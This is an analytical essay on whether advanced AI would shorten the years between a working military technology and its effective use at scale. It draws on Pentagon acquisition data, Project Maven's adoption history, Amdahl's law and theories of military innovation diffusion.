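# Whether advanced AI would shorten the time militaries take to adopt it

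## What a military adoption lag is and how long it lasts

A military adoption lag is the time between a technology working and military units using it effectively at scale. For a major weapon, it often lasts more than a decade. During those years, officials must agree that they want the weapon and find money for it, engineers must turn a demonstration into something soldiers can rely on, factories must build it, and units must learn to fight with it.

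Artificial intelligence is something armed forces adopt, and it could also help them adopt other things faster. AI able to write software, design weapons, plan supplies, draft manuals and train people could take over much of the work done during the lag. Whether the lag would then shrink depends on how much of it is spent on such work and how much on waiting, arguing, building and practising.

### From a working technology to combat power

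The Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, sets out the official sequence of steps for the largest US programmes in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. Other countries use different names for the steps, but any force that buys complicated weapons has to take roughly the same ones.

The sequence starts with a requirement, a formal statement of what the force needs and what the weapon must be able to do. Officials then compare ways of meeting it, and Congress has to supply the money. These steps can be held up for years before anyone builds anything. Jake Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes how the US Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its RQ-4 Global Hawk drone and spend the money on a drone better suited to a battlefield with heavy jamming, but congressional committees have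 repeatedly blocked the move.

Next, contractors build prototypes and draw up a preliminary design, and the programme formally enters development at a decision point called Milestone B. Engineers then complete the design, build the system and test it. Milestone C allows production to start at a low rate. Around this time the weapon goes through operational testing, in which typical users try it under realistic combat conditions, and officials then decide whether to build it at full rate. The steps overlap, so the factory may be building early copies while testing continues. Saving a year on one step therefore does not always bring the end date forward by a year.

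A military that can produce a new system may still struggle to produce it in quantity. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler writes that it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The initiative also came with no new doctrine (the official account of how a force fights, which its members are taught) and no changes to how units are organised, so the units that did get drones had no guidance on how to use them.

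That last step, integration, is easy to overlook because it happens after the weapon arrives. The U.S. Army's *Leader's Guide to Equipment Fielding* (2025) describes how unit leaders have to get rid of old equipment, take in the new, and often rebuild the unit around a different structure while new people are still joining. Army units rotate through eight-month periods of modernisation, training and missions, so a unit that misses its modernisation period could wait sixteen months for the next one.

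### Where the lag ends

People who disagree about how fast armed forces adopt technology are often talking about different finish lines.

First use is the easiest stage of adoption to reach. SpektreWorks, a small American firm, won a contract in the summer of 2025 for a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS, and less than a year later the drone was flying in combat in the war with Iran. The firm had reverse-engineered it from Iran's own Shahed drones, so the concept was already known to work. Even so, this was remarkably fast by Pentagon standards, and Steckler treats it as a lesson in hiring small specialised companies. It remains unclear how many LUCAS drones the firm can build.

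The lag can also be measured to a later point, when the first unit is equipped. For the US Army's new armoured vehicle, the AMPV, this happened when one brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division received its vehicles. Defense Daily's *Army Achieves First Unit Equipped With AMPV* reported that the Army had not yet decided on full-rate production at that point. Most statistics use a slightly more demanding official marker, initial operational capability. DAU defines this as the point at which some of the units due to get a system have it and can both employ and maintain it. The system reaches full operational capability when all of those units have it and can employ and maintain it.

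Neither milestone shows that units fight better with the weapon than without it. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle, and helicopter crews already had too much to watch. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, says the Army named it the top aviation battalion of 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army had adopted the technology if adoption means equipping units, but it never did if adoption means using the technology effectively.

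The adoption lag lasts until a technology is in wide, effective use, which is the stage that matters for the balance of power. It is also the hardest stage to put a date on, because no formal event marks it. A drone can reach combat within a year of its contract and still be many years from changing how an army fights.

### Adopting AI, and adopting what AI designs

Military adoption lag can mean two different things. It can be the time armed forces take to adopt AI itself, such as a model that helps staff officers plan or a program that steers a drone, or the time they take to adopt weapons that AI has helped to design.

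When the AI is purely software, copying it costs almost nothing, so the production stage nearly disappears. The military still has to approve the software and connect it to usable data, and people have to be willing to rely on it. During the US Navy's fighting against Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, according to a defence official whom Steckler interviewed. The update was already available, so the delay at that point came only from the captain's doubt, which may well have been reasonable.

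Adopting a missile that AI designed is different from adopting AI. The missile may have no AI on board, and it still needs explosives, a factory, a test range, storage and trained crews, as a missile designed by people would. The buyer doesn't need to have adopted AI either, because the contractor's engineers can use it on the buyer's behalf. An army could ban language models from every headquarters and still field AI-designed missiles. Adopting AI for desk work also wouldn't by itself replace an army's missiles from the 1990s.

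The lags affect each other. If test offices, depots and training schools adopt AI, every later weapon might arrive sooner, including those that AI designs. Autonomous drones are hard to classify because they carry AI but also need batteries, motors and someone to launch them.

### How long it takes now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months (eleven years) from programme start. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over twelve years. For the remaining 15, the date was either unreported or classified.

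Programmes tend to deliver later than estimated. GAO reported in 2024 that programmes that had delivered took eleven years on average, rather than the eight originally planned. In the 2026 assessment, two programmes had officially delayed their first capability by about a year or more, and eight others had postponed tests or production decisions that delivery depends on. GAO expects the average delivery time to rise.

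The Pentagon also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* says the aim is to field a prototype within five years that leaves units with some usable capability. Large programmes often take much longer. GAO's 2025 assessment repeats its 2024 finding that prototyping programmes that then join the standard route at the start of development plan on ten years in total. The XM30, an infantry combat vehicle, expected to take at least 134 months, no better than the average for major programmes. A project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber now plans on 14 years. GAO sees growing evidence that programmes on the faster route do not deliver usable weapons any sooner, and it attributes much of the problem to immature technology. Of the 40 programmes that entered the route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so before their technologies were ready.

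The F-15EX fighter program went better. The Air Force started it on the faster route in September 2019, basing it on a design the United States was already selling abroad, and the fighter reached initial capability in July 2024.

Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, reports a more encouraging result. Antón measured 128 major programmes from formal approval of development or production, which comes later than the start GAO often uses. The programmes took an average of 7.6 years to reach initial capability. Those approved before 2010 averaged 8.1 years and those approved since then averaged 5.1, a statistically significant difference.

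But some of that improvement is probably an illusion, because Antón left out programmes that had not reached initial capability by April 2025, when the data end. This excludes most of the slow programmes of the past decade. One approved in 2018 could appear in the sample only if it took about seven years or less, while one approved in 1995 could take twenty and still count. The recent group also has only 24 programmes, and Antón cautions that they may be simpler than the older ones. The Pentagon may have become faster, but it is hard to say by how much.

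None of these figures measures the adoption lag exactly. GAO's count often begins before the technology works, so its eleven years include some invention. Both counts stop at the first units. A better guide to the middle of the lag is the 17 programmes in Antón's data that skipped development because their technology was already fairly mature. They took an average of 3.5 years from production approval to initial capability. The F-15EX took just under five years. So even when the technology is ready, a large American weapon seems to need about three to five years to reach its first units. The full lag also includes agreeing on a requirement and finding money beforehand, and equipping the remaining units and learning to use the weapon well afterwards. A reasonable but rough guess for the whole lag is ten years for a big system in peacetime.

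Small systems and software can at least reach first use faster. The Pentagon's separate route for software aims to deliver a first usable version within a year, though Antón notes that most projects on it are smaller and simpler than a major weapon programme.

### The fitness test that took twelve years

Some changes take this long even when they involve almost no technology. Steckler describes the US Army's effort to replace its old fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. The Army began work in 2013 and, after four years of research, piloted a new six-event test in 2017. It spent years adjusting the test while units struggled with the logistics, and made it official in 2022. Problems persisted, Congress got involved, and the Army resumed work on the test.

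The resulting fitness test, which the U.S. Army phased in from June 2025, has five events, including a deadlift, a plank and the same two-mile run (*Army establishes new fitness test of record to strengthen readiness and lethality*, 2025). The Army drew on nearly a million test records to set the new standard. The last revision alone involved 18 months of analysis, according to the Army's *Army introduces new fitness test for 2025*, and some soldiers had until January 2026 to meet the standard.

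A capable AI could presumably have done the 18 months of analysis in days. It could not have produced the million records, because soldiers had to lift, drag and run to generate the data, and Congress would still have been involved. Steckler goes a bit too far in inferring that if a fitness test takes twelve years, transforming how the military fights will be even harder. No war depended on the fitness test, and a force under threat will give a new weapon more attention than an exercise routine. A new missile also affects relatively few soldiers, while a fitness test affects all of them. Still, the case makes it hard to believe that engineering is the only thing that keeps an army from changing quickly.

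### What advanced AI would add

Advanced AI means AI that does most skilled cognitive work at least as well as human professionals, and much faster or more cheaply. The AI that armed forces use in late 2026 is narrower. Steckler finds that the US military's AI consists mostly of applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, such as the Maven targeting system, and that drones with AI guidance still need a pilot. Advanced AI could take on whole jobs, such as planning a test, running the simulations, redesigning the part that failed and rewriting the manual to match, with people checking the results. Having it would not by itself provide a test range, a budget or the authority to approve anything.

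There are three views on whether advanced AI would shorten the adoption lag, both for itself and for the weapons it helps create. One is that it would, because much of the lag consists of skilled work that AI could do faster. Another, which draws on Michael Horowitz's and Jeffrey Ding's theories of how organisations and countries absorb technology, is that the slowest steps would keep the lag long however fast the others became. A third is that urgency and policy matter more than capability, so a frightened government would field weapons sooner than a complacent one with much better AI.

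## The case that advanced AI would shorten the lag

The argument that advanced AI would shorten the adoption lag in calendar time usually begins with research. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, inventing weapons day and night. He expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

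This forecast needs faster adoption as well as faster invention, because an army must build modern tanks, crew them and learn to use them before it can fight with them. With a ten-year lag, the first tanks would reach units after the laboratories had moved on to stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner's main historical example, the 1991 Gulf War, also leaves out the time adoption takes. A US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He credits this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, but that lead was in weapons the coalition's units already had and had trained with.

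Aschenbrenner argues, in part, that robot factories would multiply and produce weapons in enormous numbers. He also thinks superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's forces before anyone had deployed AI widely, which would bypass the lag without shortening it. He concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one made its first deployment, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years past the level once expected at the end of that boat's service life. Faster invention isn't enough in this scenario, because the submarines still arrive on the old schedule.

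### Where the time would come from

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gives a fuller account of how AI could speed up adoption itself. In *The Platform* he divides the work of putting a technology into use into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can eventually speed up all five. Combined with Aschenbrenner's automated engineers, the case has these premises:

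1. Skilled human thought is the scarce input at every stage.
2. AI labour can be copied and run in parallel, which ends the scarcity.
3. AI can do the paperwork, and can also redesign the process that demands it.
4. A capability delivered as software needs no new factory.
5. A capable system adapts to its users, so they need less training.

Decent evidence suggests that a shortage of skilled thinking causes some of today's delay. GAO blames immature technology for much of the trouble on the Pentagon's faster acquisition route. Making a technology ready is largely engineering, and advanced AI could do a lot of it. It is harder to argue that this shortage causes the delay at every stage of adoption. Even the F-15EX, which had a proven design, took years to reach its first units.

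Copying matters partly because it would let a programme do more tasks at once. Redoing skilled work is expensive today, so programmes have little reason to write a maintenance manual for a missile whose design might change next month. If AI could rewrite the manual overnight, the programme could start early on the manual, the training course and the factory layout, and could do this for three rival designs before choosing one. The lag would shrink even if each task took as long as before, because more tasks would overlap.

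However, these copies need secure computers to do classified work. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. The Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data and has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones, so for now the supply of AI labour for classified programmes depends on whether Congress approves the money.

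Aschenbrenner expects AI to become much easier to adopt once it passes a certain level of capability. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, he thinks today's models take a lot of work to fit into an organisation, but a "drop-in remote worker" would start with the knowledge of the organisation and its tasks that a good new employee soon acquires. Drexler similarly argues that people would need less training to use complicated machines because they could ask the machines for instructions. Both ideas are plausible for a planning tool or a radar display, but less convincing for a tank crew, whose members also have to practise with one another.

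In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler writes that credible timelines for AI-driven changes in force posture might be years rather than decades, and that realistic scenarios might take only months. He adds that these timelines do not cover when the changes would begin. He also assumes that governments have coherent objectives, which he admits is problematic. In his scenario, AI makes rapid change feasible and urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine. Leaders still have to be alarmed enough to want the change, so his argument depends partly on the view that urgency determines the lag.

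### Weapons design

Suppose engineers want a cheap missile with a certain range and weight. An automated design search generates thousands of candidate shapes and engines, estimates each one's performance in simulation, then varies the best ones and repeats. The engineers then build only a few. AI could widen the search, write the simulations and work out why a design failed.

Much of the time saved would come from building fewer prototypes. If a hypothetical programme built and tested six prototypes in a row, at six months each, replacing three with simulation would save eighteen months, provided that the simulation caught the faults those three would have revealed. Simulations are most reliable for designs similar to those engineers have already tested, so the saving would probably be smallest for the most original weapons.

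The Pentagon wants to work this way. Its January 2026 AI strategy lists a project named Ender's Foundry to speed up AI-enabled simulation (Department of War, 2026). Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to develop new capabilities from technical intelligence about foreign weapons, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".

People did something similar without such a system when they copied Iran's Shahed drone to make the LUCAS. AI might have finished the drawings in a day, which would have been a real gain. But a new drone also needs motors, explosives and test flights, so "hours" can only describe a design or a software change, such as a new setting for a jammer. The two projects are statements of intent and don't yet show that AI has brought any weapon into service sooner.

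Drexler would reply that AI can design the production line too. *The Platform* describes specialised machines that would make parts faster and more cheaply than general-purpose robots. AI could also redesign a missile so that existing factories could build it from parts that are easy to buy. Redesigning the missile looks more promising in the near term, because people would first have to design, build and debug a new production line.

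### Logistics

Missing spare parts or mechanics can delay initial capability even after a weapon has arrived. Software can use sensor readings and repair records to estimate which parts will soon fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. The US Air Force already uses such software, called PANDA. A new weapon has few repair records, so AI would have to start from engineering models and improve its estimates as the first units used the weapon.

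AI could also save time earlier, in supply planning. Planners have to decide which spares to order, how many, and where to keep them, often long before anyone knows how quickly the parts wear out. AI could compare thousands of plans, identify a component with a two-year waiting list, and revise the orders each time the design changed. Ordering that component a year earlier could bring the programme forward by up to a year, but someone would still need the authority to buy it before the design was final.

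The Pentagon does not yet do this well. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that his department was really good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains and logistics all the way back to procurement. He said this after noting that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and he questioned whether the supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years.

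### Paperwork

Some of the lag is time spent waiting for an official to read a document. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot that applies AI to one source of this delay, the classification of sensitive information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained in a memo that wrong classifications slow innovation and put important data out of reach of the people who need it. Over-classification can, for example, keep a test result from an engineer or a design from an ally. The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages.

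The pilot will use ACME, a set of AI tools the Air Force developed, and should begin with a small deployment within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials could make. The plan therefore begins to change the process as well as using AI to fill in existing forms faster. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce errors and help information move. He also warned that it might misclassify material faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many harmless releases. The pilot has no results yet, and it isn't clear how many months classification adds to a typical weapon programme.

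### What Maven shows

The best real test of the argument so far is Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have AI find objects in drone video. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets and the weapons to strike them.

Maven has greatly sped up targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, puts its output at about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media (2026). An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the project, told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS,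 repeats that estimate, which implies a starting point of 100 targets a day or fewer. It also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff.

These numbers strongly support the premise that AI can replace scarce skilled labour. However, they measure how many targets the system can process, which rose fivefold, while the number of strikes rose much less. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or 7% of the 5,000 that Maven could reportedly handle. Perhaps there weren't 5,000 targets a day worth hitting, or perhaps aircraft and bombs set the limit. US forces did hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Manson cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that AI need not be the reason.

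*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. One Army targeter told Manson that he clicked "accept, accept, accept" with little idea of why the machine had flagged each target. A headquarters that processes fifty times as many targets but makes more mistakes may not have adopted the technology well.

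Adoption took much longer than the output figures might suggest. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017 and had algorithms running in Somalia by the end of that year. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it improved, more than half of its detections were wrong. Google let its contract lapse after its employees protested. The system arguably proved itself only in 2022, when an Army headquarters used it to pass possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 267 of them on the busiest day. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that Congress was holding up the project's move to new management that October.

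In March 2026, nine years after the project began, the Pentagon ordered the Maven Smart System to become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget. The adoption lag should be measured from when the technology worked, which it didn't in 2017. Measured from the war in Ukraine in 2022, the lag was about four years. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the system was already in use in every regional and functional command.

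Formal status is also a poor sign of when people started using Maven. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University argues in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that the system spread so fast because it had so little structure, and that earlier formal status would probably have slowed it. The drawback was that the armed services don't really begin work on doctrine, organisation and training until a system becomes a programme of record, so Maven reached tens of thousands of people before there was formal training for them.

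Maven's user base has grown very fast, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the Pentagon wants to reach three million users, about thirty times as many. Language models may have made Maven more attractive, but Mazol links the latest doubling to the war with Iran. Because capability and urgency increased at the same time, we can't tell from the growth which mattered more.

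The clearest sign of a shorter lag is how quickly the US military adopted a language model. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and by the spring of 2026, less than a year and a half later, US forces were reportedly using it through Maven in a war. This required no new factory or platform. Replacing Claude after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic was harder. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work and that he couldn't easily switch on other models.

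### What the argument still has to establish

Maven's fiftyfold gain came in the work the system does after adoption. To shorten the lag, AI has to speed up the work of adoption, such as winning a budget, finishing a design, passing tests and training units. The Maven record contains little evidence of that, partly because AI could not have done such work for most of those nine years.

Supporters of the argument need to show that skilled work accounts for most of the lag. If six years of a ten-year lag go on tasks that AI could do in one, the lag falls to five years. If only three of the ten years go on such tasks, even instant AI leaves a lag of seven, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Supporters must also show that institutions would act on the results. An AI that finishes a design in a week saves little time if the engineers who must approve it need a year to check it.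 Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on how the military assimilates it, and compared the problem to being offered a feast with one's jaw wired shut.

The case is strongest for software that runs on computers a military already owns, and fairly strong for small drones made from parts already in production. It is weakest for ships and aircraft, where a new factory or a long series of physical tests may take years even with AI. The most persuasive evidence would be an ordinary peacetime weapon programme that used AI at every stage, from the first requirement to the last training course, and delivered the weapon to units in half the usual time.

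## The case that the slowest steps would keep the lag long

AI could halve the time it takes to deliver a weapon only if it sped up steps that now take more than half of that time. People who expect the lag to stay long rely heavily on this arithmetic, which comes from an argument about computers.

### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s some computer designers expected that many processors working together would soon outdo the fastest single one. Gene Amdahl disagreed in his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. About 40% of the instructions that computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data. This work apparently had to be done in sequence, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl estimated that even if engineers cut the housekeeping to a half or a third of that amount, it would limit the machine to five to seven times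 its sequential speed.

Amdahl made the argument in words. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote it out as a formula in order to criticise it. In general form, if a share p of the time goes on work that someone can do s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the original time is 1, the work that nobody can speed up still takes 1 − p, and the rest takes p/s instead of p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the speed-up is 1 divided by that total. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

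The formula applies to any job whose steps follow one another, not only to computing, because the times of the steps add up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science and guesses that about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is deep thinking and routine mathematical work. On that guess, mathematics would go at most ten times faster even if AI did all of that work instantly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to people working with AI agents. A person still has to think through whatever is new in the task, and adding more agents does not speed that up. Weapon programmes need a lot of this thinking, as well as factories and test ranges.

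### A 120-month programme

The following example is illustrative. It describes a ten-year programme whose stages follow one another, and the split between stages is invented.

| Stage | Months now | Design 10 times faster | Requirements also 10 times faster | Both instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and funding | 24 | 24 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Design and software | 36 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Production set-up | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
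| Testing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Training and doctrine | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 87.6 | 66 | 60 |

Design takes 30% of the programme's time, so doing it ten times faster makes the whole programme 1.37 times faster. Better AI that made design a hundred times faster would save only another three months.

Speeding up requirements and funding as well brings the total down to 66 months. This assumption is generous because, although AI could draft a requirement and compare the alternatives in days, Congress would still vote on budgets once a year. Even if these two stages took no time, the total would be at least 60 months.

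Sixty-six months is a little over half of 120, so Amdahl's law is compatible with a large cut in the lag. Anyone who thinks the lag would stay near ten years needs a further argument, such as that the slow steps could get slower. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes how this can happen in chip design. AI agents can produce more variants of a circuit than engineers and their checking tools can examine, so the number of candidates rises while the number of accepted changes falls. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, reports speed-ups of up to fifty times on one part of the work, but Wang warns that such figures don't measure an equal cut in the time to deliver a chip. Similarly, if AI tripled the number of missile designs and the military had the same test ranges, each design could wait longer to be tested. A programme manager could avoid this by sending only the best designs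 to the range, if simulations were good enough to identify them.

### What becomes scarce when thinking is cheap

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, gives a military version of the argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He agrees with the optimists that skilled thinking is the scarcest input at every step of developing a weapon today. But he concludes that if AI made thinking abundant, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that bring data back from the battlefield.

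AI would still need laboratories and test ranges to supply measurements. It might propose a new material for a missile's nose, but someone would have to make the material and test it at high temperatures. AI would also need current battlefield data, because enemies change their tactics and an AI with year-old data would design weapons against tactics that were out of date. Lavelle therefore wants every American platform to have a fast satellite link, so that data from a two-hour flight or a two-week submarine mission could reach a data centre within seconds.

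Lavelle expects AI to accelerate the development cycle and thinks the tempo of military innovation could shift from decades to weeks. That is hard to reconcile with his own list of scarce things, because refitting an assembly line and finding the skilled workers to run it would usually take longer than weeks. He advises preparing early. If the Pentagon kept buying large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons, flexible production lines would already be running when AI produced a better design. The lag for the same AI could then be much shorter in a country that had prepared than in one that had not.

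### Eight barriers

Steckler offers the fullest list of what slows the US military down. He sorts the barriers to adopting AI into eight kinds, with autonomous drones as his case study:

- technical problems
- cultural inertia
- bureaucratic processes
- political obstacles
- industrial challenges
- testing and evaluation
- integration into units
- oversight, meaning the human decisions and approvals that a mission requires

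AI could do much of the work on some of the slowest steps. Many of the technical problems are engineering problems. For example, the best object-detection models that run on a drone's own computer perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and AI engineers could try to close that gap. AI could also draft contracts and analyse test results.

AI is less helpful when people do not want the change. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who then ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed calls for more drones because they would take away from aircraft with pilots. Members of both parties in Congress lobbied for years to keep the Navy's troubled Littoral Combat Ship programme going, partly to protect thousands of manufacturing jobs. AI could have given their opponents better analysis, but probably neither dispute was about a lack of analysis.

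The eight barriers do not give a value for p. They overlap, and some, such as politics, can hold up a programme at any stage, so it isn't possible to put a number of months on each and add them up. Steckler's evidence makes it unlikely that design accounts for most of the lag, but it is less informative about how far AI could shorten the rest.

### Parts, workers and engines

The best evidence for a long lag is in production, at least for drones. According to Steckler, Chinese companies supply 90% of the American commercial drone market and more than 80% of the world's. American drone makers also depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that let a drone steer itself. But a drone needs more of the simpler chips used for flight control, radio and sensors, and China is on track to control the market for those.

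US rules limit the use of Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States a hundred times more expensive. The manufacturer is an interested party and the figure seems very high, but the dependence of US drone makers on Chinese components is well documented. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

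American labour is expensive too. A drone maker in Kyiv pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American worker earns more than $5,000. Higher wages can delay adoption at scale because a given budget buys fewer drones, though they do not delay the first drone, since the Pentagon can pay them.

Other limits come from suppliers. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a start-up that builds crewless ships, told Steckler that some electronic parts for its motors have only two or three suppliers in the world. Shipbuilders also compete with AI companies for engines, because Caterpillar builds the same ones for the generators that data centres buy in bulk. The effort to build more capable AI is therefore slightly slowing the production of one kind of autonomous weapon.

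Production has to continue after units receive their first weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that any technology that gives one side an advantage becomes an obvious target for the other. Modern firepower would destroy the key platforms quickly, so an army would have to keep replacing them. The rate of resupply would therefore limit even a military that had fully absorbed human-level AI.

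Better engineering could ease some of these supply limits. AI might design a motor that uses less of a scarce mineral, or a control board that uses chips made in friendly countries. But new mines and chip factories would still take time to build, and Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts after years of trying to replace them, despite having every reason to hurry. China would face far fewer of these limits, so the minimum time the United States needs to equip its forces with drones would not apply to every country.

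### Organisations that have to change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, focuses more on the military adopting a technology than on its production. His adoption-capacity theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. A force needs the means to buy or build the technology. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, it also needs the internal capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations.

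Horowitz applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). His financial questions are what each unit costs and whether the technology has a commercial basis. He also considers organisational obstacles, asking whether the innovation disrupts what the force sees as its central task or threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots. His example is the aircraft carrier, invented in 1918 by the Royal Navy, which had the world's best battleship fleet and at first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for it. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare.

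Advanced AI would probably lower the financial requirement, because design and software would become cheaper, but it could raise the organisational one. A crew has to change little to use a slightly better radar, but a great deal to adopt a swarm that makes its ship obsolete. If AI produced more weapons like the swarm, the average lag might get longer even as each design took less time. But Horowitz's theory also allows for fast adoption. He thought military uses of AI might spread quickly if they stayed close to commercial products, and he was writing about narrow AI, which could not have helped a navy reorganise itself.

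Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that countries gain power from a new technology more by spreading it widely than by inventing it. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) notes that the United States used machines across almost all of its industries in the late nineteenth century, though it didn't make the most sophisticated ones. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy.

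In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the idea to armed forces by studying electricity. The key inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but electricity took many decades to spread through the branches of the world's militaries, into radios, searchlights, submarines and fire control for guns. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to support much more. Russian electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

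This history supports a long lag for AI as a whole better than it supports a long lag for any single weapon. A navy could fit radios years before it had electrified everything else. Advanced AI could also help organise its own adoption, by planning the new factory and writing the training course, which electricity could do little to help with, so "decades" seems too confident. However, the quick addition of a language model to Maven shows only that a force can adopt one use of AI fast when the surrounding system already exists.

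### Ways around the formula

People who expect a short lag can reply that militaries don't have to keep the same stages in the same order. Except for running steps in parallel, such changes would generally raise p, the share of the time that AI can shorten, and Amdahl's formula would still apply.

The formula adds up the times of steps that follow one another. When steps overlap, the total depends on the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, which engineers call the critical path. In the 66-month version of the example, running training alongside testing would cut the programme to 46 months, and running production set-up alongside both would cut it to 26. That is far below the 60-month limit, even though AI has not made any of those three stages faster. The programme still cannot finish sooner than its longest fixed step, which is 20 months here.

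Fully overlapping testing, training and production is unrealistic. Crews cannot train properly on a missile whose controls may change after next month's test, and a factory may have to scrap tools it bought for the old design. AI could easily redo the manuals and drawings, but the physical work is harder to protect from design changes. Wang points out that changing one line of a chip's design can have large physical effects, and that some changes force engineers to repeat almost all of their earlier checks. The same problem would arise if a missile's designers moved its antenna halfway through flight testing.

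AI can also save less time when a programme's steps already overlap. Suppose that production set-up takes place entirely within the 36 months of design, so that the programme lasts 100 months. Designing ten times faster would then save 16 months instead of 32, because the programme would still have to wait for production set-up to finish.

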